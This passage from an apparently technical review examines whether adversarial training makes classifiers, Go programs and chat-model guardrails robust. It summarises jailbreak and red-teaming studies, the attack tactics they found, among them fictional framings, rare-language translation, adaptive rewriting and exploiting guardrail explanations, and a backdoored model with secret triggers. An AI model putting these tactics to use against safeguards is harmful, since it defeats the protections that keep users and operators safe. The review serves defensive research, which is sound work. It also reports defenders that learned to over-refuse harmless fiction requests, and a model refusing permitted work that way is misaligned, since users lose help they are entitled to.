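This makes sense for a model's own behaviour, but it doesn't help a filter that has to judge what other people write. Understanding the text is a large part of such a filter's job, as with the invented threat about the place next door.

### Why the team didn't use a trained attacker

Frequent retraining needs a steady supply of new attacks, which is expensive when people write them. Ziegler and colleagues tried to train a language model as the attacker, but nothing could reliably check whether its rewritten snippets still contained an injury. They reasoned that if a model could do this, they should use it as the classifier.

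They therefore rewarded the attacker for snippets on which two classifiers strongly disagreed, since one had to be wrong. The mistake was often a false alarm rather than a missed injury. The attacker also kept writing similar snippets, a problem called mode collapse that later teams also had.

In 2021 and 2022, Redwood tried other automatic attacks built on generative models, and these didn't seem to improve the training much either. With a small generative model, the search could end in a string of apparently random words that the model rated as likely text and the classifier rated as harmless.

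Filan objected that a trained attacker could still help by finding snippets for people to label, since the labels would give the classifier new information. Ziegler agreed that the team had probably overstated its case, but he still thought an attacker built from the same starting model, with no additional data, shouldn't be able to beat the classifier reliably.

Later systems could check the generator's output automatically. DuoGuard checks its rewrites with a model 16 times the size of its classifier, which would be slow as a filter but is practical during training. Many of GPT-Red's goals, such as getting an agent to delete a folder, are concrete enough for a program to check. Neither method would have worked as easily for Redwood in 2022, when even large models often misread a subtle injury.

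### Would a stronger model have caught the failures?

Quintin Pope, commenting on dmz's reassessment, gave the sentence about the exploding eyes to GPT-3, a much larger model than Redwood's classifier. GPT-3 got it wrong when he asked whether the text contained violence or injury, but found the injury when he told it to go through the text step by step.

Thomas replied that this was unsurprising, because he had built the example to fool one particular model. He argued that what matters is how easily someone with the rewriting tool can find a failure in whichever model is being defended. Pope answered that the example had also fooled GPT-3 until the model reasoned, so the reasoning had made the difference. He agreed that it would be interesting to attack a classifier that reasons first. Redwood's tool would need changes for that, because it traces a single score back to individual words.

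Thomas is right about how to measure robustness. Testing a model on an attack made for a different model gives little evidence of how hard it would be to make a new attack for the model being tested. But Pope's result is relevant to the diagnosis, because it suggests that better reading would have removed some of the failures without adversarial training.

Redwood faced this question as early as the project's announcement, *Redwood Research's current project*. The team decided not to count one missed injury as flagrant because smaller language models also seemed not to detect that anything bad had happened, although the largest GPT-3 model did. By that standard, the same mistake becomes more serious as the classifier gets more capable.

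### Do larger classifiers learn more from the same attacks?

Ziegler and colleagues expected larger models to do much better but to remain in "qualitatively the same situation". The best test of this so far is *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, by Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024). They trained classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters on tasks such as detecting spam. Their main attack, the gradient-based GCG, added ten word fragments to the end of a text.

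Larger classifiers were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest classifier almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

Adversarial training worked at every model size. Each round added 200 new attacks to the training pool, and after five rounds the attacks' success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models used more computing power overall because each round took much more. But they needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, which supports dmz's view that Redwood's small classifier was part of the problem. The comparison with Redwood isn't perfect, because a string of stray word fragments is probably easier to learn to ignore than a cleverly worded description of an injury.

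Howe and colleagues then moved the string from the end of the text. When it was 90% of the way through, the larger classifiers kept most of their resistance, while the smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When it was at the beginning, no classifier of any size resisted it well, though the team ran this compute-intensive test only once per model. The larger classifiers had learned something broader than discounting the last ten fragments, but none had learned to ignore a meaningless string wherever it appears.

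The strength of the training attack mattered too. Classifiers of all sizes trained against GCG also resisted a weaker attack. Training on random strings cut GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75%, but it helped larger models less. Howe and colleagues suspect that simple tricks are enough to improve a very weak classifier, but that one that already resists about half of the attacks needs better examples.

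Fomin's results also give little reason to expect size alone to solve the problem. The drop on unfamiliar datasets ranged from 8 to 16.5 percentage points across language models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Standard remedies, such as giving some training examples more weight, didn't eliminate it.

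## Do more rounds of attack and training close the gaps?

dmz hoped that frequent retraining would keep forcing attackers to change tactics until they had few left. Redwood never tried it, but several teams have since repeated the cycle of attack and training and measured the defender after each round. The cleanest results come from the board game Go. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of defending KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, against attackers trained to beat it.

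### Why Go is a clean test

A Go program chooses moves instead of classifying inputs, but the contest between attacker and defender is otherwise the same. The rules of Go determine who won, so the result doesn't depend on a judge who could make mistakes. The rules also fix the threat model, because the attacker can only make legal moves. Over-refusal has no equivalent in Go, since a program can't protect itself by declining to play.

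KataGo plays Go far better than any human. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of moves the program evaluates before it plays. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman with 64 or more visits per move.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker that beat KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes this "cyclic attack". The attacker builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them, and it still predicts a win many moves after the game is lost. One of the researchers learned to play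 the attack by hand. The trained attacker otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs.

### Three defences

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's training games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from hand-made positions that contained the cyclic attack. The defended program never lost to the original attacker. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further against it, the attacker's win rate rose from 0% to 92%. This extra training used 8% as much computing power as the defence had.

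Researchers also found a different weakness, which they call the gift attack. KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then stops it from capturing back. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and from a newer cyclic attack to the training games. But another variant of the cyclic attack beat KataGo's May 2024 version.

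Tseng and colleagues next tried to defend KataGo with nine rounds of attack and training, starting from the undefended 2022 version. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its win rate stopped improving. The attacker then trained against the improved defender. The ninth defender beat every earlier attacker, losing at most a few percent of games. But after a final period of training against that defender, the ninth attacker won 42% of games, even when the defender searched 65,536 visits per move. The attacker's entire training used 26% as much computing power as the defender's.

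The team also trained an attacker that had never played the first eight defenders. Its training took less than 5% of the compute used to train the ninth defender. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096.

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Its developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group of stones is safe, and that this rule fails on large rings. For their last defence, Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Without adaptation, the original attacker won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits.

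| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| Hand-made positions (December 2023) | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions (December 2023) | Cyclic variant | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions (May 2024) | Cyclic variant | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic variant | 65,536 | 42% |
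| Vision transformer | Cyclic variant | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of the successful attacks were versions of the same trick, differing in the size and position of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. A person can learn to defend against all of them from one explanation. The defender evidently learned to handle each version it met without learning the general rule that a ring can be captured. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself is unlikely to explore such positions.

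*Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024), a shorter account of the work, reports that the defence did increase the compute needed to find new attacks. The increase depended on how far the defender searched. Against the ninth defender at 256 visits, the separately trained attacker was winning over 60% of games after the equivalent of 500 days on one Nvidia V100 chip, sooner than the original attacker had managed against the undefended KataGo. At 4,096 visits, however, it had stalled at 4% after 1,401 days, whereas the original attacker had quickly become effective against deep search.

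Over the nine rounds, training attackers to find weaknesses also took 18 times as much computing power as training defenders to resist them. (The ninth attacker still used only 26% as much as the defender, presumably because the defender's total includes KataGo's original training.) Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, if researchers can find attacks with less computing power or get the defender to learn more from each one. This is possible, but nine rounds didn't cover every variant of even one trick.

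### Four experiments with language models

In 2026, three teams reported how language-model defenders changed over several rounds. In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues trained a chat model to refuse disguised harmful requests. Their attacker started with no example jailbreaks and had to find its own ways to reword requests. It earned a high reward only if the defender answered and the answer still served the original request.

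*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) studies a guardrail that approves or blocks each action an AI agent proposes. When a guardrail explains why it blocked something, an honest user can fix the problem, but an attacker can use the explanation to plan the next attempt. After each round, a language model revised the guardrail's written rules for what to block and what to reveal, while the guardrail model's weights stayed fixed.

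In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a prompt classifier against an attacker that keeps a growing pool of strategies and combines them when one fails. The Microsoft study by Bullwinkel and colleagues, whose method is called AdvGRPO, varied the attacker's strength.

These teams measured different things:

| System | Defender | Judge | Attack budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHASE | Llama 3.1 chat model, 8 billion parameters | Language model that rates how specific and convincing an answer is | 8 rewrites per request in training; not reported for the tests |
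| FORK | Guardrail running on Qwen3-32B in training | Program that checks whether the harmful action took effect | 5 attempts per goal |
| DARWIN | Classifier with 8 billion parameters | GPT-4o, which checks that a disguised prompt is still harmful | Up to 60 queries per request |
| AdvGRPO | Qwen2.5 chat model, 7 billion parameters | GPT-4.1 in training; each benchmark's own classifier in the tests | 8 attempts per goal in training; fixed lists of prompts in the tests |

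A 30% success rate therefore means something different in each system. For example, an attacker with 60 queries has far more chances than one with five attempts. Success rates are more useful for comparing rounds of the same system.

### How the gains shrink

Markasserithodi and colleagues tested each version of their defender against five published attack methods that they hadn't used in training. They scored the answers with

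$$\text{score} = (1-r)\,\frac{c+s-2}{8}$$

where $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and $c$ and $s$ rate how convincing and how specific the answer is, from 1 to 5. A refusal scores 0 and a fully detailed harmful answer scores 1.

| Round | Defender's average score against the five methods | Share of the new attacker's prompts answered | How convincing those answers were (1–5) | New attacker's average score |
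|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.479 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 0.272 | 51% | 4.79 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.162 | 62% | 2.83 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.115 | 76% | 2.38 | 0.22 |

The defender's harm score fell in every round, by 0.207, then 0.110, then 0.047. The reductions also shrank as a share of the remaining harm, from 43% to 40% to 29%. Three rounds are too few to tell whether the score would eventually reach zero or level off above it.

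The new attacker got more and more of its prompts answered, which seems to contradict this, but the answers became much less useful. By the third round the defender was often replying without giving the attacker much of what it requested. Most of this change happened between the first two rounds. After that the attacker's average score barely moved, going from 0.311 to 0.306 on JailbreakBench, which supplied half of the test requests.

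Two weaknesses lasted through all three rounds. PAIR remained the most effective of the five attack methods, scoring 0.278 on JailbreakBench. It rewrites its prompt after each refusal, whereas the attacker used in training wrote single prompts. Requests translated into less common languages scored 0.104 on the same benchmark, up from 0.040 before training. The team thinks the training slightly weakened the model's existing safeguards in other languages.

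The test also didn't include an attacker trained against the third defender, because each attacker trained against the previous round's defender. In Go, the ninth defender also looked strong until the team trained an attacker against it.

The improvement also made the defender less useful. After one round, it still answered all 100 ordinary requests, but it answered only 44% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. It answered only 8% of the questions about games and fiction. The attacker had come to rely on fictional framings, and the defender had apparently learned to treat fiction in general as a sign of an attack. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10.

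FORK levelled off sooner. Man and colleagues updated the attacker and the guardrail four times each, then tested every attacker against every guardrail on the 65 task pairs they had trained on. Without a guardrail, about 97% of the harmful goals succeeded. The starting guardrail, which had no learned rules, cut this to 51.0%. The first update lowered it to 36.5% and the second to 32.7%, but after the last two it stayed between 32.7% and 37.5%. The team deployed the guardrail from the second update because it had the best results.

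This plateau is striking because the guardrail had trained on these same tasks. Meanwhile, each new attacker did better than its predecessor against the current guardrail, but only by one to three of the 65 tasks.

A comparison on new tasks suggests that the training mostly improved FORK by letting it explain rejections without helping attackers much, which is useful but is not the same as closing weak points. With the same guardrail model and agent as in training, attacks succeeded 31.1% of the time against the trained guardrail and 30.3% against an untrained one that gave the same uninformative message after every rejection. But the agent completed 68.4% of the harmless tasks while under attack with the trained guardrail, compared with 58.6% with the untrained one. Running the same rules on a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, lowered attack success to 22.1%, a larger drop than the later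 rounds had achieved.

DARWIN provides the best evidence that more rounds help. Qi and colleagues trained their classifier for 20 rounds of 500 examples each, half of them disguised by the attacker. They then tested it on families of attack that neither the attacker nor the classifier had used in training. The share of these attacks that got through fell from 54% early in training to 26% at the end. When the attacker was limited to its initial 50 strategies, the final figure was 49%. The classifier therefore got better at catching unfamiliar attacks, apparently because the attacks it trained on grew more varied.

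It also kept its usefulness better than CHASE's defender, passing 97.6% of XSTest's safe prompts and 80.0% of the harmless requests in JailbreakBench. The JailbreakBench figure fell to 59.0% when only harmful prompts were disguised.

The 26% figure still makes the classifier look stronger than it is, because the team wrote those attacks once and didn't adapt them to the classifier. Adaptive attackers did much better in the team's other tests. An attacker with 150 strategies succeeded on 84% of requests against the classifier saved when the pool held 50 strategies. Later classifiers resisted earlier attackers better, just as OpenAI's later models resisted more of GPT-Red's attacks. Qi and colleagues conclude that the defender keeps improving but new attacks keep exposing weaknesses.

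### When old weaknesses come back

One possible cause of a plateau is that the defender forgets how to stop earlier attacks. Suppose an agent's guardrail can closely check either invoices or senders' identities, but not both. A forged invoice gets past it 10% of the time when it is checking invoices and 60% of the time when it is checking senders. For an attacker posing as a colleague, the figures are reversed. If the guardrail always trains against only the latest attack, the attacker keeps switching to the other one, and the success rate keeps jumping between 10% and 60%.

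FORK's training tries to prevent this by keeping every earlier version of both players. Let $M_{ij}$ be the share of harmful goals that attacker version $i$ achieves against guardrail version $j$. Before each round, the system solves

$$\max_x \min_y \; x^{\mathsf T} M y$$

where $x$ and $y$ are lists of probabilities for choosing each attacker and each guardrail. The solution gives more weight to the opponents that are hardest to handle, including old ones. In the invoice example, each player would choose its two versions equally often, and the attacks would succeed 35% of the time. To do better than that, the guardrail has to learn both checks at once, and it now has a reason to, because it keeps meeting both attacks.

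Man and colleagues found some evidence of forgetting. The attacker from the second update was the strongest against the guardrail from the third, even though two newer attackers existed. When the team trained only against the latest opponent, attack success on new tasks was 36.2% instead of 31.1%. They ran each version once, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Forgetting doesn't explain the results in Go, because the defender's training data still included games from all earlier rounds, and each new defender beat all the earlier attackers. The attackers also improved, and the ninth beat every defender, so the defender was still vulnerable at the end.

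### When the attacker is too weak

A defender can also stop improving because its attacker has stopped finding anything new. In Go, the defenders from rounds five, six and eight seemed unusually strong because the attackers trained against them won few games. The ninth attacker then beat all three. Tseng and colleagues conclude that these defenders were no more robust than the last one, and that the attackers trained against them had got stuck. Someone who stopped after round eight could have wrongly concluded that the defence had worked.

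The mathematics of training makes it easy to get stuck. Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker makes eight attempts at each goal and learns from how each one compares with the others:

$$\hat{A} = \frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r$ is the attempt's reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the eight rewards. A positive $\hat{A}$ makes similar attempts more likely. If all eight get the same reward, $\sigma$ is zero and the system skips the group. If an attack works once in 100 tries and every failure scores zero, the attacker learns nothing from the 92% of groups that contain no success. The attacker therefore learns less as the defender gets stronger.

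To reduce this problem, Bullwinkel and colleagues gave partial credit and trained the attacker alone before the game began. Without that initial training, attack success on WildJailbreak averaged 32.1% instead of 21.8%, although the results varied a lot between runs.

Defenders can get stuck in the same way. CHASE's defender was trained with a similar method, but on most prompts it either refused every time or complied every time, so the training had few differing responses to compare. After this training, the defender refused only 48% of the attacks that had worked on the original model. Markasserithodi and colleagues then collected its best refusals, had another model write the missing ones, and trained the defender to imitate them.

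The benefit that Bullwinkel and colleagues got from a larger attacker varied by test:

| Measure | 7-billion attacker | 14-billion attacker |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench attacks that succeed | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | 31.7% | 21.2% |
| DAN attacks that succeed | 25.7% | 24.0% |
| Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | 95.6% | 88.8% |

Some of the extra safety on WildJailbreak may come from refusing more requests of every kind. The team also trained only one defender against each attacker. When they repeated their full method with three random seeds, the WildJailbreak result had a standard deviation of 5.4 points, so chance could account for much of the 10.5-point gap. This experiment is therefore weak evidence that stronger attackers produce stronger defenders, though the idea is plausible.

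The near-identical results on DAN suggest that a larger attacker doesn't help much if it uses the same kind of attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker, like CHASE's, mostly presented its requests as fiction. They stopped training once the attacker's reward levelled off, because they expected further rounds to fit the defender more closely to that narrow range of attacks.

CHASE includes a more direct test of variety. Markasserithodi and colleagues trained a second defender in the same way, but on attacks written by PAIR. It resisted PAIR much better than the main defender, with a score of 0.195 on JailbreakBench compared with 0.565 after one round (lower is better). But its average across all five methods was worse, at 0.342 compared with 0.272, so testing only against PAIR would have made it look like the stronger defender.

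Qi and colleagues show that a defender's success in its own training game can be misleading. When they ran DARWIN's attacker against three defenders that Wen and colleagues had trained with MAGIC, it succeeded on 97% to 100% of requests, within 60 queries each. Against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 defender, it needed fewer than three queries on average. In Wen and colleagues' own tests, only 19.8% of WildJailbreak attacks had worked on their 7-billion-parameter model. Such failures seem to be common. Man and colleagues cite *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and others, among the work showing that adaptive attacks routinely break published defences that had withstood fixed attacks.

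### When the judge miscounts

A plateau can also come from the measurement. Let $s$ be the true share of attacks that succeed, $m$ the share of successes that the judge misses, and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The reported success rate is then

$$s(1-m) + (1-s)f$$

Suppose the judge misses 10% of successful attacks and counts 5% of failed ones as successes. If the true success rate falls from 20% to 5% to zero, the reported rate falls from 22% to about 9% to 5%. The reported rate can't fall below 5%, even when the defender makes no mistakes. Missed successes are more dangerous because they can bring the reported rate to zero while a weakness remains.

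In CHASE, the choice of measure determines whether the new attackers appear to improve. Their success rate rises from 51% to 76% if every answer counts as a success, but falls by more than half if answers are weighted by quality. Markasserithodi and colleagues prefer the weighted score because simple counts treat vague or useless answers as successful jailbreaks. Weighting makes sense for measuring harm, but it can make a defender look safer than it is if the judge underrates a short answer that contains the one fact the attacker needed.

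Qi and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro re-score the attacks that GPT-4o had judged, and the success rates changed by no more than about two percentage points. The choice of judge therefore made little difference to their results, but this is only a partial check because two language models may well make the same mistakes.

Miscounting is a less likely explanation for FORK's plateau, because a program checked whether each harmful action had taken effect, for example whether a payment had gone to the attacker's account. Miscounting can't explain the Go result, because the ninth attacker's 42% is the share of games that KataGo lost.

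## Is the space of adversarial inputs too large to cover?

After nine rounds of attack and training, KataGo still lost to new versions of one trick. Someone who writes prompts can vary far more than a Go player can, and one argument against adversarial training is simply that there are too many possible inputs. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model knows 100,000 tokens, the number of prompts exactly 100 tokens long is

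$$100{,}000^{100} = (10^5)^{100} = 10^{500}$$

If there are $10^{500}$ possible prompts, a billion training examples would cover a fraction of $10^{-491}$ of them. A billion times more examples would only raise that to $10^{-482}$. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, but even if only one in $10^{300}$ made sense, there would still be $10^{200}$ sensible ones.

The number of possible prompts does not by itself show that training can't cover them, because image classifiers work despite the same problem. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, so there are about $10^{7398}$ possible pictures. A network trained on 50,000 of them can label about 95% of new photographs correctly, because it generalises from the examples. For some tasks, a simple rule can even cover the whole space. A one-line program can correctly decide whether any of the $10^{500}$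 prompts contains the word "kill", without training on any of them.

The argument therefore needs two more premises, neither of which follows from the number of possible inputs. The first is that some errors remain after training. The second is that an attacker can reach one of them, meaning that the threat model permits the input and a search can find it.

A large input space helps an attacker who will accept any error. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) studied a model that the organisers of a 2023 contest had trained to misbehave in response to secret trigger phrases. A search found phrases that set off the misbehaviour about 99% of the time, but it recovered only about 17% of the secret triggers, against a baseline of 14%. A filter that blocked the secret triggers would have missed most of the phrases that worked, and Maloyan attributes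 this to the enormous number of possible phrases.

### Why a tiny error region can be close to everything

Geometry gives some reason to think that attackers can reach the remaining errors. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, introduced a task with an exact right answer. Each data point is a list of 500 numbers that lies on one of two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. The classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on.

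A small neural network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. The researchers then searched for errors by moving points along the inner sphere, which never changed the correct label. The nearest error they found was on average only 0.18 from a random starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that something like this must happen to any classifier that makes errors on this task. Let $\mu$ be the share of the inner sphere that the classifier gets wrong, and $n$ the number of dimensions. The average distance from a random point to the nearest error is then at most about

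$$d \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the number of standard deviations above the mean beyond which a share $\mu$ of a normal distribution lies. For an error region of 1%, this number is 2.33. The square root of 500 is 22.4, so the distance is $2.33/22.4$, or about 0.10. For an error region of one in a million, the number is 4.75 and the distance is 0.21.

| Share of the sphere that is misclassified | Largest possible average distance to an error |
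|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 |
| 1 in $10^{12}$ | 0.31 |
| 1 in $10^{29}$ | 0.50 |

Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance to the nearest error. To push errors half a radius away, a developer would have to make them rarer than any test could measure.

The cause is a property of high-dimensional spaces called concentration of measure. The squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about $1/\sqrt{500}$, or 0.045. Nearly all points are therefore close to the equator, whichever direction one calls "north". A polar cap with 1% of the surface reaches down to a latitude of about 78 degrees on an ordinary globe, but to about 6 degrees in 500 dimensions.

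A cap is also the best case for the defender. The isoperimetric inequality, the theorem behind the bound, implies that errors in any other region of the same size are at least as close to the rest of the sphere. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains a similar inequality for normally distributed data. Gilmer and colleagues trained networks of three very different designs, and all of them came close to the bound.

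Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a related result about the borders between classes. Suppose a classifier gives some label to at most half of a sphere. A random member of that class is then misclassified, or is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a point with another label, with a probability of at least

$$1 - V\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{n-1}{2}\,\varepsilon^2\right)$$

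where $V$ measures how concentrated the class is. If the class is spread evenly over half of a 500-dimensional sphere, $V$ is 2. At a distance of 0.2, the formula then leaves at most 0.006% of the class safe.

However, this theorem counts a nearby point as adversarial whenever the classifier gives it a different label, even if that label is correct. If two classes each fill half of the sphere, even a perfect classifier has such points all along the border. Gilmer and colleagues' theorem counts only points that the classifier gets wrong, so it is the stronger evidence of a weakness.

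### Do the sphere results apply to real data?

The bound only applies to a classifier that makes errors, and Gilmer and colleagues found one that made none. It was a simple network whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, so they could check the whole sphere exactly. With unlimited training data, it classified all of the infinitely many points correctly, which shows that an infinite space is not always too large to cover.

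But when trained on only a million points, the same network still had adversarial examples, even though its estimated error rate was below one in ten billion. In another run, the team started the network from a perfect solution and continued ordinary training. The average loss fell, but errors appeared within 1,000 steps. Ordinary training can lower the average loss by making a classifier more confident on typical points while it gets a few rare ones wrong, whereas adversarial training at least targets the rare ones.

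Using real pictures of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error region that contained 1% of the images and lay an average distance of 6.59 from an image. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away. The geometry of the digits therefore doesn't force errors to be so close, and better training could move them further away.

Shafahi and colleagues extended their result to pictures with pixel values between 0 and 1. Their formula for attacks of Euclidean size $\varepsilon$ is

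$$1 - U\,\frac{\exp(-2\pi\varepsilon^2)}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

where $U$ is the highest density of the class compared with an even spread over all possible pictures. At $\varepsilon = 10$, the fraction is about $10^{-275}$, so the formula guarantees nothing once $U$ exceeds $10^{275}$. That number sounds unreachable. But suppose each of a small photograph's 3,072 values varies evenly over 80% of the scale instead of all of it. The density is then $0.8^{-3072}$, or about $10^{298}$. Real photographs are far more concentrated than that, since neighbouring pixels tend to be alike.

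High dimension alone doesn't make images easy to attack either. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. This adds dimensions, but they proved that it doesn't change the best achievable robustness if the size of the attack is scaled to match. Enlarged digits with 3,136 pixels were much harder to attack than CIFAR-10 photographs with 3,072 values. They conclude that the complexity of the images matters more than their dimension, and that the exact limits for real images are impossible to know. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise calls the sphere result a warning about geometry, not a proof that robust image classifiers are impossible.

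Similar inequalities hold for text if distance is measured by the number of tokens replaced, even though text is made of separate tokens and an attacker can't move a prompt by a tiny distance. If a filter passes at least half of all strings of 100 tokens, then at least 96% of all such strings are within 20 replacements of one that it passes. But this result is about random strings. Replacing 20 tokens of a real threat may turn it into a harmless message, which the filter is right to pass.

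People recognise cats and trucks in the same high-dimensional space without being so easy to fool. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured one difference between people and networks. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until a CIFAR-10 network was more than 90% confident that the picture belonged to a chosen class, such as cat. They estimated that such pictures vary in about 3,060 of 3,072 independent directions, whereas real photographs of one class vary in only about 10 to 20.

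A region that extends in almost every direction is close to almost any picture, which would explain why a small change can turn a dog into a "cat". In a comparison of 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions resisted attacks better, but even the most robust still accepted vastly more pictures than people would. The estimate for people is probably too low, because it comes from photographs in standard collections, and people also recognise sketches and very noisy pictures. But such a large difference suggests that the difficulty comes mostly from what networks learn, not from the size of the space.

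### Blind spots far from the training data

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, suggest why networks learn such regions. Natural pictures lie near a thin surface in the space of all pictures, and a network can classify points on the surface well while getting nearby points wrong. Adversarial training corrects the network in a small ball around each training picture. They prove that this works with enough training pictures, but that the number needed can be very large.

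With too few training pictures, there are gaps between the balls. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (*The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, 2019) tested networks that Mądry and colleagues had hardened. For each test picture, they measured the average distance to the five nearest training pictures, using a network's internal features instead of raw pixels. The further a test picture was from those training pictures, the more often attacks on it succeeded.

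They then created such pictures on purpose, by slightly lowering the contrast of handwritten digits and making the background a little lighter. People could still read the digits easily, and so could the network. But its resistance to attack almost disappeared:

| Digits | Accuracy without attack | Attacks that succeed, usual limit | Attacks that succeed, reduced limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.2% | 9.7% | – |
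| 10% less contrast | 98.3% | 75.2% | 15.2% |
| 10% less contrast, lighter background | 98.5% | 93.7% | 82.5% |
| 30% less contrast, lighter background | 98.1% | 99.95% | 99.95% |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because lowering the contrast makes any given change to a pixel relatively larger. For that column, Zhang and colleagues reduced the limit on pixel changes by the same proportion as the contrast. The lower limit removes most of the effect when the contrast is only 10% lower and the background is unchanged. It doesn't when the background is lighter, or when the contrast alone is 30% lower, in which case 82% of attacks still succeed.

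A developer can close this blind spot by adding digits with different contrasts to the training data. Zhang and colleagues accept that, but they think nobody can list every such variation for complex pictures. They estimate that about half of CIFAR-10's ordinary test photographs are already in blind spots. By their measure of distance, the altered digits were hardly further from the training data than the originals, so a developer couldn't reliably use that measure to detect them.

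### How far scale has helped with images

If blind spots are gaps between training pictures, more pictures should help, and they have, but slowly. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 300 million artificial pictures in the style of CIFAR-10. It kept 74% accuracy under attack, compared with 46% for Mądry and colleagues' network seven years earlier. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed the 2024 network first on RobustBench, a public ranking of hardened image classifiers.

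Bartoldson and colleagues also trained many smaller networks and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off at about 90% accuracy under attack, even with unlimited data. Getting close to 90% would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest AI chips of the time. Their record network had used more than $10^{21}$ operations. The curves describe only the methods of 2024, so a better training method could change this forecast.

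People who took a small version of the test also scored only about 90%. The original label no longer fitted roughly a tenth of the attacked pictures. For example, one picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse to the people taking the test. This is label drift again, which the limit on pixel changes was supposed to prevent. A network that failed on those pictures wouldn't necessarily have a weak point, so 100% is the wrong target for this benchmark.

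*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 existing image models on broader changes, such as coloured patterns laid over a picture. These changes weren't tuned against each model, so they are milder than a true worst case. On average, the attack success rate was 3.2 percentage points lower with ten times more training data and 13.4 points lower with a model ten times larger. If the trend for data continued, reaching a 10% success rate would take about 250 trillion pictures. But one model trained on a carefully selected dataset already had a rate of 10.3%. It matched models trained on about 155 times as much data, so the choice of examples evidently matters more than the number.

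The team also trained a network on pictures covered by geometric patterns. It learned to handle patterns with new shapes but not patterns with new colours. A person would hardly notice the difference between these two kinds of change. In a test, six people averaged above 93% accuracy at every level of difficulty.

### Language attacks have no agreed boundary

For images, a limit on pixel changes at least defines which inputs training has to cover. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that language models have no comparable limit. A chat model should never give a dangerous answer, whatever the prompt, so researchers usually let the attacker write anything.

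Some prompts produce harmful text without revealing a weakness, such as a request to repeat a harmful paragraph the user pasted in. Rando and colleagues point out that there is no general standard for which prompts should count as attacks. Without one, nobody can say what share of the attacks a defence covers, and two teams can report very different success rates for the same model.

They add that people still find stronger attacks than automated methods do. GPT-Red outperformed human testers, which suggests that this is no longer true for prompt injection. Their point about the missing boundary still holds, because OpenAI had to set its own rules for which of GPT-Red's attacks were valid.

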